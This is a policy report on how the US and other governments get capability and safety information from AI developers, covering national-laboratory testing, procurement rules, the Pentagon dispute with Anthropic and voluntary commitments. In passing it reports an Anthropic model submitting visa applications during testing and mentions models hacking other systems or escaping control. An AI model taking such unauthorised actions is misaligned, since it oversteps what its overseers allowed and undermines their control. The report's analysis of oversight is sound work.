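In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories also use. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) says that researchers with security clearances would advise on safety, and that OpenAI hoped for wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. By August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), the model's planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats".

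Installing o3 on Venado meant putting the model's weights on the laboratory's own processors. This brought the US government physically closer to the model than AISI usually gets, since the leading developers refused to give the British government their models' weights in 2023. But the public terms don't specify whether laboratory staff may examine the weights, remove the safeguards or retrain the model, and neither announcement includes any findings about what o3 can do.

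Other projects mainly gave information to the company. At a session across nine laboratories, more than 1,000 scientists tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback "to inform future system development", according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). Scientists also learn about a model's limits when it fails on their own problems, but no public compilation of their findings exists.

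In July 2026, OpenAI promised trusted laboratory leaders early access to selected models so that they could prepare workflows and evaluations. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) also commits $4 million in coding tools for about 2,000 researchers at laboratories and universities, and $3 million for two large scientific projects. One project would map where AI can already support significant scientific advances, partly to inform governments, and could produce a useful public account of AI's scientific abilities. The rest of the package does more to help the laboratories use OpenAI's products than to help them inspect the models.

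This work has produced modest public findings about model capabilities: a mild uplift in written tests, an inconclusive trial with ten people, and some practical weaknesses of models in a laboratory.

### What each side learned

NNSA learned how the Claude models it tested answered nuclear questions, and could judge the answers against classified knowledge. It also saw how the classifier handled the invented prompts. It is not known to have received any real user conversations, so it may not know whether anyone trying to build a weapon has asked Claude for help.

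Anthropic obtained the list of indicators, NNSA's assessment of its test labels, and a working classifier. It is unclear how much Anthropic learned about the answers that had worried NNSA. OpenAI got feedback from scientists, help with designing biology tests, and a role in the laboratories' daily work.

The detailed results of the top secret tests have not been released. Anthropic has not published the indicators either, and research on Venado takes place on a classified network. The classifier's overall scores are public, as are the Los Alamos biology results, including each participant's passes and failures.

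### The order of February 2026

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute over Pentagon contract terms. *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (Axios, 2026) reported that Claude was available at the time across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 employees, and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that, according to a National Nuclear Security Administration spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology.

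It is not publicly known whether NNSA's testing continued. Despite the order, CAISI kept its testing agreement with Anthropic, and parts of the NSA were using Mythos 5 by June. But testers have to use a model to test it, so a ban on using a product can also stop the government from learning about its dangers. The worry in Britain has been that companies will withdraw from voluntary testing, but in the United States the government put the arrangement in doubt, because of a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

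Anthropic's system cards contain little evidence of what happened next. The risk summary in February's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but the equivalent heading in April's card for Mythos Preview names only chemical and biological risks. Anthropic adopted a new safety policy between the two, which could explain the change.

### Fields without a government monopoly

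Nuclear weapons are unusually well suited to this trade because the government keeps the most important knowledge secret by law and fissile material is controlled. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that biology differs on both counts, because people can grow or engineer a biological threat with commonly available equipment. The main barrier is practical skill, which thousands of university and company scientists have.

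A developer can test biological risks without a weapons laboratory. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts question a version without safeguards and asked people with biology doctorates to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. It publicly reported that every plan had critical shortcomings. Researchers can also run larger trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, about 15 times as many as in the Los Alamos trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which covers computer-based work, novices with AI outperformed those without it on seven of eight benchmarks. The models often scored even higher on their own.

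A filter is also harder to build for biology than for nuclear weapons. Few ordinary users need the details of a nuclear weapon's design, but students and drug companies routinely put DNA into bacteria, and an attacker might do the same. A classifier that flagged the Los Alamos task would also flag a great deal of legitimate work.

Hacking falls somewhere between the two, because the NSA knows secret methods but private security researchers also know a great deal. In such fields an agency has to offer something else. AISI gets its access by providing free expert labour, and CAISI can arrange classified rooms for the few questions that need them. The method of testing on invented examples applies more widely, because any two organisations that cannot show each other their data could use it.

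### The five tests

NNSA presumably learned details about particular answers from its own tests, but the results are secret. The Los Alamos study identified specific weaknesses, such as the imaginary red buttons, without precisely measuring o1's overall effect.

NNSA could check Claude's answers itself and confirm the labels on the invented prompts. It had no known way to check Anthropic's account of how the classifier performs on real conversations. Anyone can check the Los Alamos totals against the published results for each participant.

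The information was slow to arrive. Anthropic announced the classifier 16 months after the nuclear tests began. Los Alamos published its study of o1 a year after the model's full release, by which time the laboratory's supercomputer was already running o3.

Claude's answers to classified questions gave NNSA new information that it could not have obtained from a system card. The biology results were also new, though a larger trial outside government soon followed.

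Anthropic used NNSA's expertise to build the classifier and ran it on live traffic. No government decision is publicly known to have resulted from the nuclear or biology tests.

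## Conditions in government contracts and grants

Many public bodies buy AI. An agency can refuse to sign a contract until the seller has answered its questions, and it can write further reporting duties into the contract. US agencies have had a standard list of questions for sellers since December 2025 and a standard contract clause since October 2026. Most of what the list covers is already on the leading developers' websites.

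### How a purchase produces information

An agency usually starts with a tender, the document that invites companies to bid. It can include questions about the model in the tender and reject any bid that doesn't answer them. It can also require the seller to deliver documents with the software as part of the purchase. The contract can let the agency inspect records or run its own tests, and can require the seller to report faults and security incidents by a deadline. If the seller breaks these terms, the agency can withhold payment or end the contract.

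A company that dislikes the questions can decline to bid, so these conditions don't give a government the power to compel answers. But in the United States, a contractor that knowingly lies about something material to payment can be liable for triple damages under the False Claims Act.

A buyer's leverage depends on how much the sale is worth to the developer. Suppose a contract would earn a developer $20 million in profit. The developer will gladly supply a user guide to win it. But if the contract also requires training records, and the developer sees a 1% chance that they will leak to a rival and cost it $3 billion, the expected loss is $30 million and the developer should turn down the contract. An ordinary customer can therefore expect documents that cost the developer little to disclose, and only a very large one can hope for more.

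### What US agencies must ask for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for federal purchases. It issued a general memorandum on buying AI in April 2025 and a more specific one on December 11. In the second, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, carried out an order by President Trump against "woke AI", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Russell Vought, the office's director, told agencies to request four things from every seller of a language model:

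1. The acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product.
2. Model, system or data cards. These typically summarise the training process, the known risks, the measures against them and the model's benchmark scores. Vought notes that sellers rarely produce all three kinds.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to report outputs that break the two principles. A general email inbox is enough.

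An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. Vought's examples fall into four groups:

| Subject | What an agency may request |
|---|---|
| Training and configuration | Steps that affect factual accuracy; standing instructions to the model; the kinds of output that filters block; red-teaming for bias; any development outside the United States, by activity and country; changes made to satisfy foreign regulators |
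| Evaluations | Results and methods of the seller's bias tests; benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy |
| Customer controls | Tools for adding instructions or filters; tools for comparing models; features that cite sources |
| Changes by a reseller | Filters, instructions or further training that a seller has added to another company's model |

The list contains nothing about hacking, biological weapons or a model's ability to escape control. Vought told agencies to limit extra requests to matters directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality, so the memorandum is little help to an agency that wants to know whether a model can write software for cyberattacks. He also told agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring sellers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights.

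The memorandum's rules do not fully cover the agencies with the most reason to ask about dangerous abilities. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages their operators to follow it. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security sets a broader standard for those systems. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs officials to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

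Hickok (2026) criticises Vought's memorandum for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. The memorandum's text supports both criticisms. The bias results come from the seller's own tests, and agencies must add the new terms to an existing contract before extending it, but only "to the extent practicable". The memorandum also expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

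Another weakness is that a model can change after the sale. In the April memorandum, Vought advises agencies to consider requiring fresh disclosures when a seller adds new AI features to a product they already use.

### How much of this is already public

When an agency buys a model directly from a leading developer, the required documents are generally already public. The second item on Vought's list is the system card, and the developer has to publish its use policy and user guides for its other customers. An agency that asks only for the minimum is therefore making the least demanding kind of request.

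The optional items overlap less with system cards. Developers often publish benchmark scores and red-teaming summaries, but they have less reason to publish a list of the countries where they did the work or of the changes they made for foreign governments. A reseller's filters and instructions won't be in the developer's system card, and they may determine how the product behaves. An agency is most likely to learn something new from these answers, though they would hardly help it judge whether the underlying model is dangerous.

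### The contract clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, turned some of these requests into contractual duties. It published drafts of the clause in March and June 2026 and the final version at the end of September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause is a "class deviation", a change to GSA's regulations that applies before formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19. GSA planned to add it in November to the standing contracts through which agencies order commercial products, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

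The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. Its main purpose is to protect that data, but it also requires the seller to supply information. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, gives the most detailed account of several of these duties:

| What the seller must supply | When |
|---|---|
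| Documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" | On request |
| A notice describing a harmful change to the model, its purpose, how the seller evaluated it and the damage found | Within seven days of identifying the change |
| Access to a replacement model, with its documentation, while the old one still runs | For at least 30 days before a major change of version, or 15 before a minor one |
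| A summary of an AI agent's recorded actions, the sources it retrieved, the models that handled each request and any access by human reviewers | Through a documented software interface |
| Notice of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours |
| Subcontractors' attestations and records of the checks made on them | To demonstrate compliance |
| A written record that the seller has deleted the government's data | When the contract ends |

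Several of these duties give the seller some leeway. The seller only has to make "reasonable efforts" to provide the replacement model, and the summary of an agent's actions covers only what the system records. If a required capability doesn't exist when the agency awards the contract, the seller can offer an interim substitute while it develops one.

The seven-day notice is the most promising item for an agency worried about safeguards, because a developer could otherwise weaken a filter without telling anyone. But the seven days start when the developer identifies the problem. If it weakens a filter on March 1 and notices the effect on March 20, it has until March 27 to report it, and the agency may have used the weaker version for almost four weeks.

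The duty also applies only when a change makes the model worse, through more bias, weaker safeguards, or less accurate and capable performance. A new version that is much better at hacking and has the same safeguards would not trigger it. The clause protects customers from a deteriorating product, but CAISI and AISI mostly want to know when a model has improved.

The 30-day period is not pre-deployment access, because it starts when a developer retires an old model, and the replacement may have been on sale for months by then. The period may also add little to what companies already do. Zava cites a public notice of September 30 in which Anthropic gave developers 61 days' warning before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 and named a newer model to replace it.

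### The right to test

The government can also run its own automated tests on the product, which partly answers Hickok's objection to self-evaluation. The tests can cover "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", in the wording quoted by Will. The last phrase is broad enough to include hacking or biology. The seller must use its best efforts to provide the tools for testing the system as the agency uses it.

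That version is suitable for a customer's tests, but not for estimating what a model could do for a determined attacker. Agencies that want a version with reduced safeguards still have to negotiate for it, as CAISI does.

An agency also needs enough test questions of its own. Suppose the current model gets 5% of an agency's cases wrong and its replacement gets 8% wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, the replacement will do at least as well as the current model in about a quarter of 100-case tests, and the agency could easily approve the worse model. With 1,000 cases, that would happen less than 1% of the time. A department that buys a chatbot to draft letters is unlikely to have 1,000 cases with agreed answers.

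An agency also should not depend on the seller's testing tools. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, the same day Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5. Zava points out that access to a new model is less useful if the customer has to rebuild its tests at the same time.

The phrase "unsolicited ideological content" worries civil-liberties groups. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but says she does not know what the phrase means and that it could become a way to reject content the government dislikes. GSA had already removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of comments. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. A vague standard also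 produces poor information, because a seller can't tell which results the government wants to see.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious use of federal buying power against an AI developer so far arose from a dispute over how the government could use a model, rather than over access to information about it. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. After the company refused to remove its safeguards against these uses, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, as Gold reports. This designation lets the government keep a supplier's products out of sensitive work. On February 27, Trump ordered civilian agencies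 to stop using Anthropic's products as well.

A week later, GSA proposed a similar demand for civilian contracts. Its first draft would have let the government use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", but the June draft narrowed this, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The first draft came out after the break with Anthropic, but the clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is dated February, so officials may have begun writing it before the break.

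Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with conflicting results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The rulings could differ because the two designations rest on different laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

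The dispute is weak evidence about whether a contract can get technical information from a developer, because the terms at issue covered permitted uses rather than disclosure. Anthropic might agree to share test results even though it would not compromise on weapons. But the government used some of the strongest sanctions available to a customer, and the company chose to litigate. A smaller agency probably could not sway a leading developer by threatening to cancel an order over a missing document.

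### What the dispute did to information sharing

Most of the known channels stayed open, including CAISI's testing agreement with Anthropic. Gold reports that Anthropic worked closely with the White House even while the case was in court, and that Trump said he no longer considered the company a national security threat. On October 27, a month after the appeals ruling, GSA expanded its purchasing agreement with Anthropic. Agencies get 40% off usage-based prices for Claude models (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The clearest possible loss is the nuclear laboratories' testing of Claude, since it is unknown whether that continued after February.

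The government's argument about influence could matter more in the long run. Any developer that updates its model, or runs it on its own servers, can influence what the model does. A customer worried about this could reduce the risk by asking which version is running, what has changed since the last one, and who can alter it. GSA's clause requests some of this information. Dropping the supplier removes the risk, but leaves the government knowing less about one of the most capable models in the world.

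Contracts can also limit what the developer learns about how the government uses its model. GSA's clause protects "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. Protecting these records makes sense for security, since a list of an agency's questions could expose an investigation. But a company needs some idea of how customers use its model to enforce a ban on a particular use, and the less it can see of government use, the less it can report about misuse or failures there.

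The August ruling points to another risk. If officials punish a supplier for what it says in public, other developers may tell the officials who buy from them less. No developer is known to have withheld a test result for this reason, though a company with something to lose would be unlikely to disclose it.

### Where buying power runs out

Agencies often buy AI from a reseller or as part of a larger software package, and the company that signs the contract may know little about the model inside. Vought concedes that what an agency can learn then depends on whether the developer will cooperate through the intermediary. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a sellers' trade association, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most sellers only integrate or use someone else's model and cannot compel its developer to disclose anything.

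GSA's June draft would have passed the duties down the supply chain to developers who had signed no contract with the government, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The final clause passes the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. It also makes allowance for sellers that have little control over a developer's decision to retire a model. They have five business days to forward the developer's notice, and must make their best efforts to provide the replacement once it becomes available.

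Standard commercial terms are a further obstacle, because a developer with millions of customers does not want to negotiate a separate agreement with each department. Crowell & Moring warned contractors in *AI for Government* (2026) that GSA's first draft would override a seller's usual terms, including terms the government had already accepted. The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting terms. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June version, and that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it. After the final text appeared, Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market. The June draft also excused sellers from documenting trade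 secrets, an exception that could cover much of what a safety agency would like to know about training.

The government backs all these duties with the threat to stop buying. The final clause lets it suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft would have allowed suspension only until the seller fixed the problem. This right gives the government the most leverage when several companies offer comparable products. If three developers make a suitable model and all three refuse the same condition, the agency must drop the condition or go without a model. The seller's financial risk is also limited. When the government ends a contract for cause, the seller is liable for the cost of removing the system only up to 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order. GSA's October agreement with Anthropic requires no minimum purchase, so Anthropic has no guaranteed revenue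 to lose.

A contract covers only what the agency buys, so it gives the agency no right to examine models that the developer is still training or keeps for its own research, although these may be the company's most capable. For example, an ordinary purchase would not have covered Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Information from a contract can also reach the wrong official. The 72-hour notice goes to the contracting officer, who manages the purchase. Somebody then has to pass it on to CAISI, and the contracting officer may not realise that a fault in an AI office assistant matters there too.

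### Grants and subsidised computing

A government that funds research can attach similar conditions to its grants. A grant agreement can divide the money into instalments and require a report before each one. It can also require the recipient to publish its test results or let an independent evaluator use the finished model, and to repay the grant if it doesn't comply.

Subsidised computing could work even better, because its conditions can apply while a model is being trained. A public supercomputer centre could release processor time in stages, each conditional on an agreed set of evaluations. It would also have its own records of how much computing the project used, so it could confirm the size of a training run without relying on the recipient.

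The difficulty is that the leading developers don't need the help. The US reporting rule proposed in 2024 applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a public supercomputer has 5,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A single run at that threshold would take

10²⁶ / (5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months, with nobody else using the machine. Conditions on public computing are therefore much more likely to reach universities and small companies than the developers of frontier models.

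Executive Order 14409 told the budget office, CISA and the National Cyber Director to identify, by July 2, 2026, federal grant funding for research on using AI to detect vulnerabilities. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the order mentions no recipients, sums or duty to report what the systems can do, and notes that the order relies on money Congress had already approved. Officials could easily require recipients to report, for each system, how many known flaws it found in a fixed set of programs, how many false alarms it raised, and what the search cost. These figures would help an agency estimate what an attacker could do with the same tools, since finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

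### The five tests

Governments get some specific information through purchasing. A notice under GSA's clause must identify a particular change and its effects, but the minimum documents under Vought's memorandum are general descriptions written for every customer.

A government that buys an AI product can test it to check the developer's claims, but it can test only the deployed version, with its safeguards on. It has to trust that the developer's documents are accurate, relying on the penalties for fraud to deter false statements.

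The information comes in time for a customer to decide whether to accept a replacement model. But it generally arrives after release, which is late for an agency trying to prepare for a new capability, and a notice of weakened safeguards can come weeks after the change.

An agency that reads system cards will already know most of what the required documents contain. It is more likely to learn something new from notices of harmful changes, records of what AI agents did, and details of a reseller's modifications.

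GSA's clause took effect only in October, so it is too early to tell whether agencies will act on what they receive. The Pentagon did act against Anthropic, but because of a disagreement over use rather than a test result.

Grants could meet the first two tests well, because an agency can specify the measurements in advance and, if it supplies the computing, compare them with its own records. Reports due at each stage of a project could also arrive before a model's release. Whether the reports would contain anything new depends on the recipient, since a university may publish its results anyway and a small company may not.

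It is unknown whether anyone has acted on capability information from a grant. The funding under Executive Order 14409 has no publicly described requirement to report such information.

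## Public pledges, questionnaires and industry forums

Developers have also promised governments information outside any contract or testing agreement. The leading companies have signed three sets of public commitments since 2023. In the first two, they agreed in loose terms to share safety information with governments. The third, from September 2026, does not include a commitment to share information with governments.

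### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the second commitment, the companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments on subjects including "dangerous or emergent capabilities". The text did not specify an agency to receive the information, a deadline or the contents of a report.

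The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than anything already on the market, so a company whose model merely matched OpenAI's GPT-4 had not committed to report on it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The commitments remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but no official was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

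In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Seven of them, including Samsung, the French developer Mistral and China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had not signed the White House commitments. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish how they were carrying out the commitments. They were also to share details they could not make public, "as appropriate", with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

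The companies promised information to their home governments, which limited who could benefit. Z.ai's promise applied to the Chinese government, so it didn't help CAISI, which later had to download the company's model to learn about it. Britain co-hosted the summit but was home to none of the 16 companies, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out.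 Each company is to set up four layers of controls and audits:

| Layer | What it does | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | The company's staff |
| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The company's staff and board committee |
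| External auditor or evaluator | Assesses independently whether the controls work | The board committee |
| Independent board committee | Oversees the other three and makes sure that problems are fixed | The committee itself |

The fullest account of the accord's wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI. In that account, none of the four layers sends information to a government, and reports go only as far as the company's board. The accord says the layers will give confidence to "each company, its customers, and the public", but does not mention the government there. It adds only that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations.

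The omission may matter little for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which already have testing agreements with CAISI. A promise to report to the government would have added most for Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the five companies with such agreements in May and are not publicly known to have signed one since. The voluntary pre-release reviews might fill the gap, but Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies knows their rules.

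In October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first "action" followed a case in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The separate request for incident reports is further evidence that the accord did not already provide for them.

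On December 3, the task force and the six companies set dates for the accord's commitments. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have its board committee meet, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so a company could hire one on time and still have no findings a year later.

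At the meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". There is no public account of whether the companies supplied the evidence for that assessment.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the accord's outside assessments and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still a good one, because the reported text requires the auditor to be external and independent but sets no standard of competence. If an auditor does write a critical report, officials will at least know to ask for it, as a British committee did with METR's review of Anthropic.

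### Did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, so leaks and press reports did not count.

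Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The two had agreed on 76% of the scores. If each had awarded points at about the rate seen in the final scores, they would have agreed on about half by chance, so their agreement was roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. Differences of a point or two between companies therefore mean little.

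OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Their average on this was 17% according to the study's summary, but the scores in the detailed table, which include full marks for Palantir, average 23%.

The average for information sharing was also 53%, but that figure is flattering. It combines four indicators with very different results:

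| Indicator | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for developing safety standards and practices | 16 |
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

All 16 earned the first point by joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up by NIST. Without that point, the average for information sharing falls to 37.5%.

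Wang and colleagues gave only Anthropic and OpenAI credit for sharing information with government, because of their 2024 agreements with CAISI's predecessor. Companies got no credit for selling AI to the government, testifying before Congress or answering an enforcement investigation. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, since it gave officials only information that was available to everyone.

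For the first anniversary of the commitments, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, this earlier review also found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on technical measures such as red-teaming.

### Why private sharing is hard to score

A score of zero in the study means that the researchers found no public evidence of sharing, not that the company told the government nothing. Google scored zero for sharing with government, although TIME reported that AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra model before launch. The commitment referred to governments in general, so this access arguably counted, but the study relied on companies' own disclosures, not press reports.

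The number of companies that share could therefore be much higher than two. If each company that shares privately had a one-in-four chance of leaving public evidence of it, eight such companies would produce two visible cases on average, the same number as two companies that always publicised their sharing. The scores alone are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

The study's scores can also be too generous. Anthropic and OpenAI earned their points for agreements that let the US institute use their models. Such an agreement shows that the government has a way to get information, but not what it received or whether it learned about a particular danger.

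Companies may have good reasons for publishing no evidence of compliance. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the 2023 commitments did not require them to publish what they had done. Wang and colleagues add that a company may lack the authority to disclose information it has shared with a government. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing.

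For information sharing, that report could be very short. A company could state which agency it briefed, when, and whether the briefing covered an unreleased model, and the agency could confirm it, all without revealing the briefing's contents.

### Safety frameworks and hedged wording

After the Seoul summit, 12 companies published safety frameworks, which are written policies on catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades them on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The grades cover only what companies have written down, so a company gets no credit for briefing officials if it has no written policy.

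Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. Similar wording would make a promise to warn a government almost worthless. Suppose a company discovers that its model can help someone make a biological weapon and tells no one. It has broken its word if it promised to notify the authorities within seven days, but not if it only promised to consider notifying them where appropriate.

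California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to make less precise promises. It allows fines of up to $1 million when they violate their own frameworks, and a precise promise is easier to break and to prosecute, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

### The OECD questionnaire

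In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, wrote a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process. The code's 11 commitments cover subjects such as risk management and public reporting. Companies signed the White House commitments but have not signed this code. Instead, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asks organisations how they follow the code in a voluntary questionnaire and publishes the answers.

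When the OECD launched the questionnaire in February 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that had promised to complete it. Several Japanese companies had also promised to, including the telecommunications groups NTT and KDDI. Every organisation gets the same questions about how it identifies risks, tests its systems, protects them from theft and responds to incidents.

These questions cover a company's procedures, but an agency seeking capability information wants measurements of particular models. A developer can truthfully and completely answer a question about testing by writing that outside experts red-team its models before release. An official would learn much more if the answer named the model and gave its test results, but the company decides how much detail to include.

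A published questionnaire is still an easy way to compare companies, because an official can read their answers to the same question side by side. If one company's answer is vaguer than a rival's, the official has a reason to ask for more. But the format is poorly suited to sensitive information, because companies know that their competitors will read the answers.

### What companies tell each other

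Companies also have a private channel in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI.

Developers in an industry forum have practical reasons to share warnings with each other. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a criminal whose account one company closes can open one elsewhere. Each member gets warnings in return for its own, whereas a government agency that only receives warnings has less to offer developers.

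The agreement is between companies, so it gives no government a right to see what they exchange. A member can presumably repeat its own findings to an official, but would have less freedom to pass on a rival's. Anyone can read the Forum's technical reports on subjects such as how to carry out a safety framework. It is not publicly known whether any warning has reached an agency through the Forum.

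Companies appear to speak more freely in the Frontier Model Forum, which has no government officials in it, than in the NIST consortium, which included the government. In their scoring study, Wang and colleagues credited a forum with sharing information on risks only if it restricted who could join and what members could do with what they learned. The Frontier Model Forum met that standard, but they found no evidence that companies shared non-public information through the NIST consortium.

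The Forum's six members also had the six highest overall scores in the study, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned up to two of the 30 points, which explains at most a fifth of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because the companies that join include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write policies and publish documents.

### What the network of institutes shares

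Governments have a forum of their own, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the AI Security Institute. Its members are the European Union and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network changed its name at a 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the United Kingdom also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

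The network mainly shares test methods. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is its first guide to best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide explains how to choose a benchmark that suits a test's purpose, how to get a model's best performance, and which settings and scoring rules to keep the same so that two results are comparable. It also covers record-keeping and common faults.

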